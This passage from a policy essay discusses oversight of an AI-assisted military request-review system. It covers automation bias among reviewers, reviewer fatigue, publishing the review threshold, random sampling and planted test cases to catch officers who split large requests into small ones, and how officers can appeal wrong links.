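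Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice, is a separate danger. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 West Point cadets to identify aircraft and then showed them advice from an AI system or a human analyst. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for members of the public of a similar age and education. But they rejected correct advice about 44% of the time, as the public did. So a military reviewer might be more likely to dismiss a correct alert than to accept a wrong one. The experiment didn't test whether people fail to act when the machine gives no warning. That failure may matter more here, because a reviewer could take the lack of an alert as proof that a request is safe.

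The army can reduce reviewers' fatigue by combining requests, so that they review fewer and more complete proposals. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of whole plans. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but this is some evidence that people think harder about a complete proposal. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating reviewers between tasks, tracking whether they disagree with the AI less often over time, and barring people from reviewing work if they benefit from its approval.

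### Should officers know the threshold?

A secret threshold would be harder to avoid, but it probably wouldn't stay secret, because officers would notice which requests went to review. Honest officers also need to know the rule to plan, and an army can hardly discipline someone for evading a limit that nobody told him about. If the army publishes its threshold and says that it adds related requests together, officers can't plead ignorance.

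Reviewers can keep their choice of which small requests to check unpredictable. If they check a random 5% of requests below the threshold, an officer who makes one small request has a 5% chance of being checked. If he splits a large request into ten small ones, the chance that reviewers will see at least one of them is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and it rises with the number of pieces. Reviewers must also look up related requests, or they will see only one harmless-looking piece.

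### Measuring the system

Splits that the system misses raise no alerts, so auditors can estimate its catch rate by planting split requests they have written themselves. If they plant 50 and the system catches 40, the best estimate of its catch rate is 80%, and the true rate for cases like these is probably between 66% and 90%. They should also record how many of the 40 the reviewers recognised, since an alert doesn't stop a split if a reviewer dismisses it. The auditors must be able to withdraw a test before anyone acts on it, because a fictitious name on a list could lead a patrol to a real person.

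Planted cases may also keep reviewers alert. Airport security staff already see fictitious guns and explosives on their X-ray screens, and get feedback when they spot one. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a rare letter T among L shapes, and planting extra Ts helped them notice the real ones. When there were two kinds of target, the benefit went mainly to the kind planted more often. Auditors who always planted obvious splits would therefore train reviewers to find mainly those. In medicine, however, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases didn't improve detection over having two people read each scan.

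The army should also review some groups that raised no alert, as banks do. A random sample would rarely catch deliberate splits, though. In the example, the system misses 0.4 splits a week among about 1,940 unflagged groups, so a sample of 100 would include a missed split only about 2% of the time. Auditors would learn more from groups just below the threshold and from pairs of requests that the software nearly linked. Such cases could show that the rule was counting wrongly even if nobody was evading it.

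Appeals reveal only some false alarms. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) shows that the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans. That is 3.3% of the appeals and 0.1% of the bans. Neither figure is an error rate, because most banned users never appealed and some of them may have been innocent. Junior officers might be even less willing to complain about a system their commander supports.

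An officer should be able to see why the system linked his requests to someone else's and ask a person outside his chain of command to correct the link. If it was wrong, the army should fix it so that the same alert doesn't recur, and remove any suspicion from his record. The people named in the requests can't ask for a correction because they don't know that the system has listed them, so they depend on the reviewer to notice a mistake.
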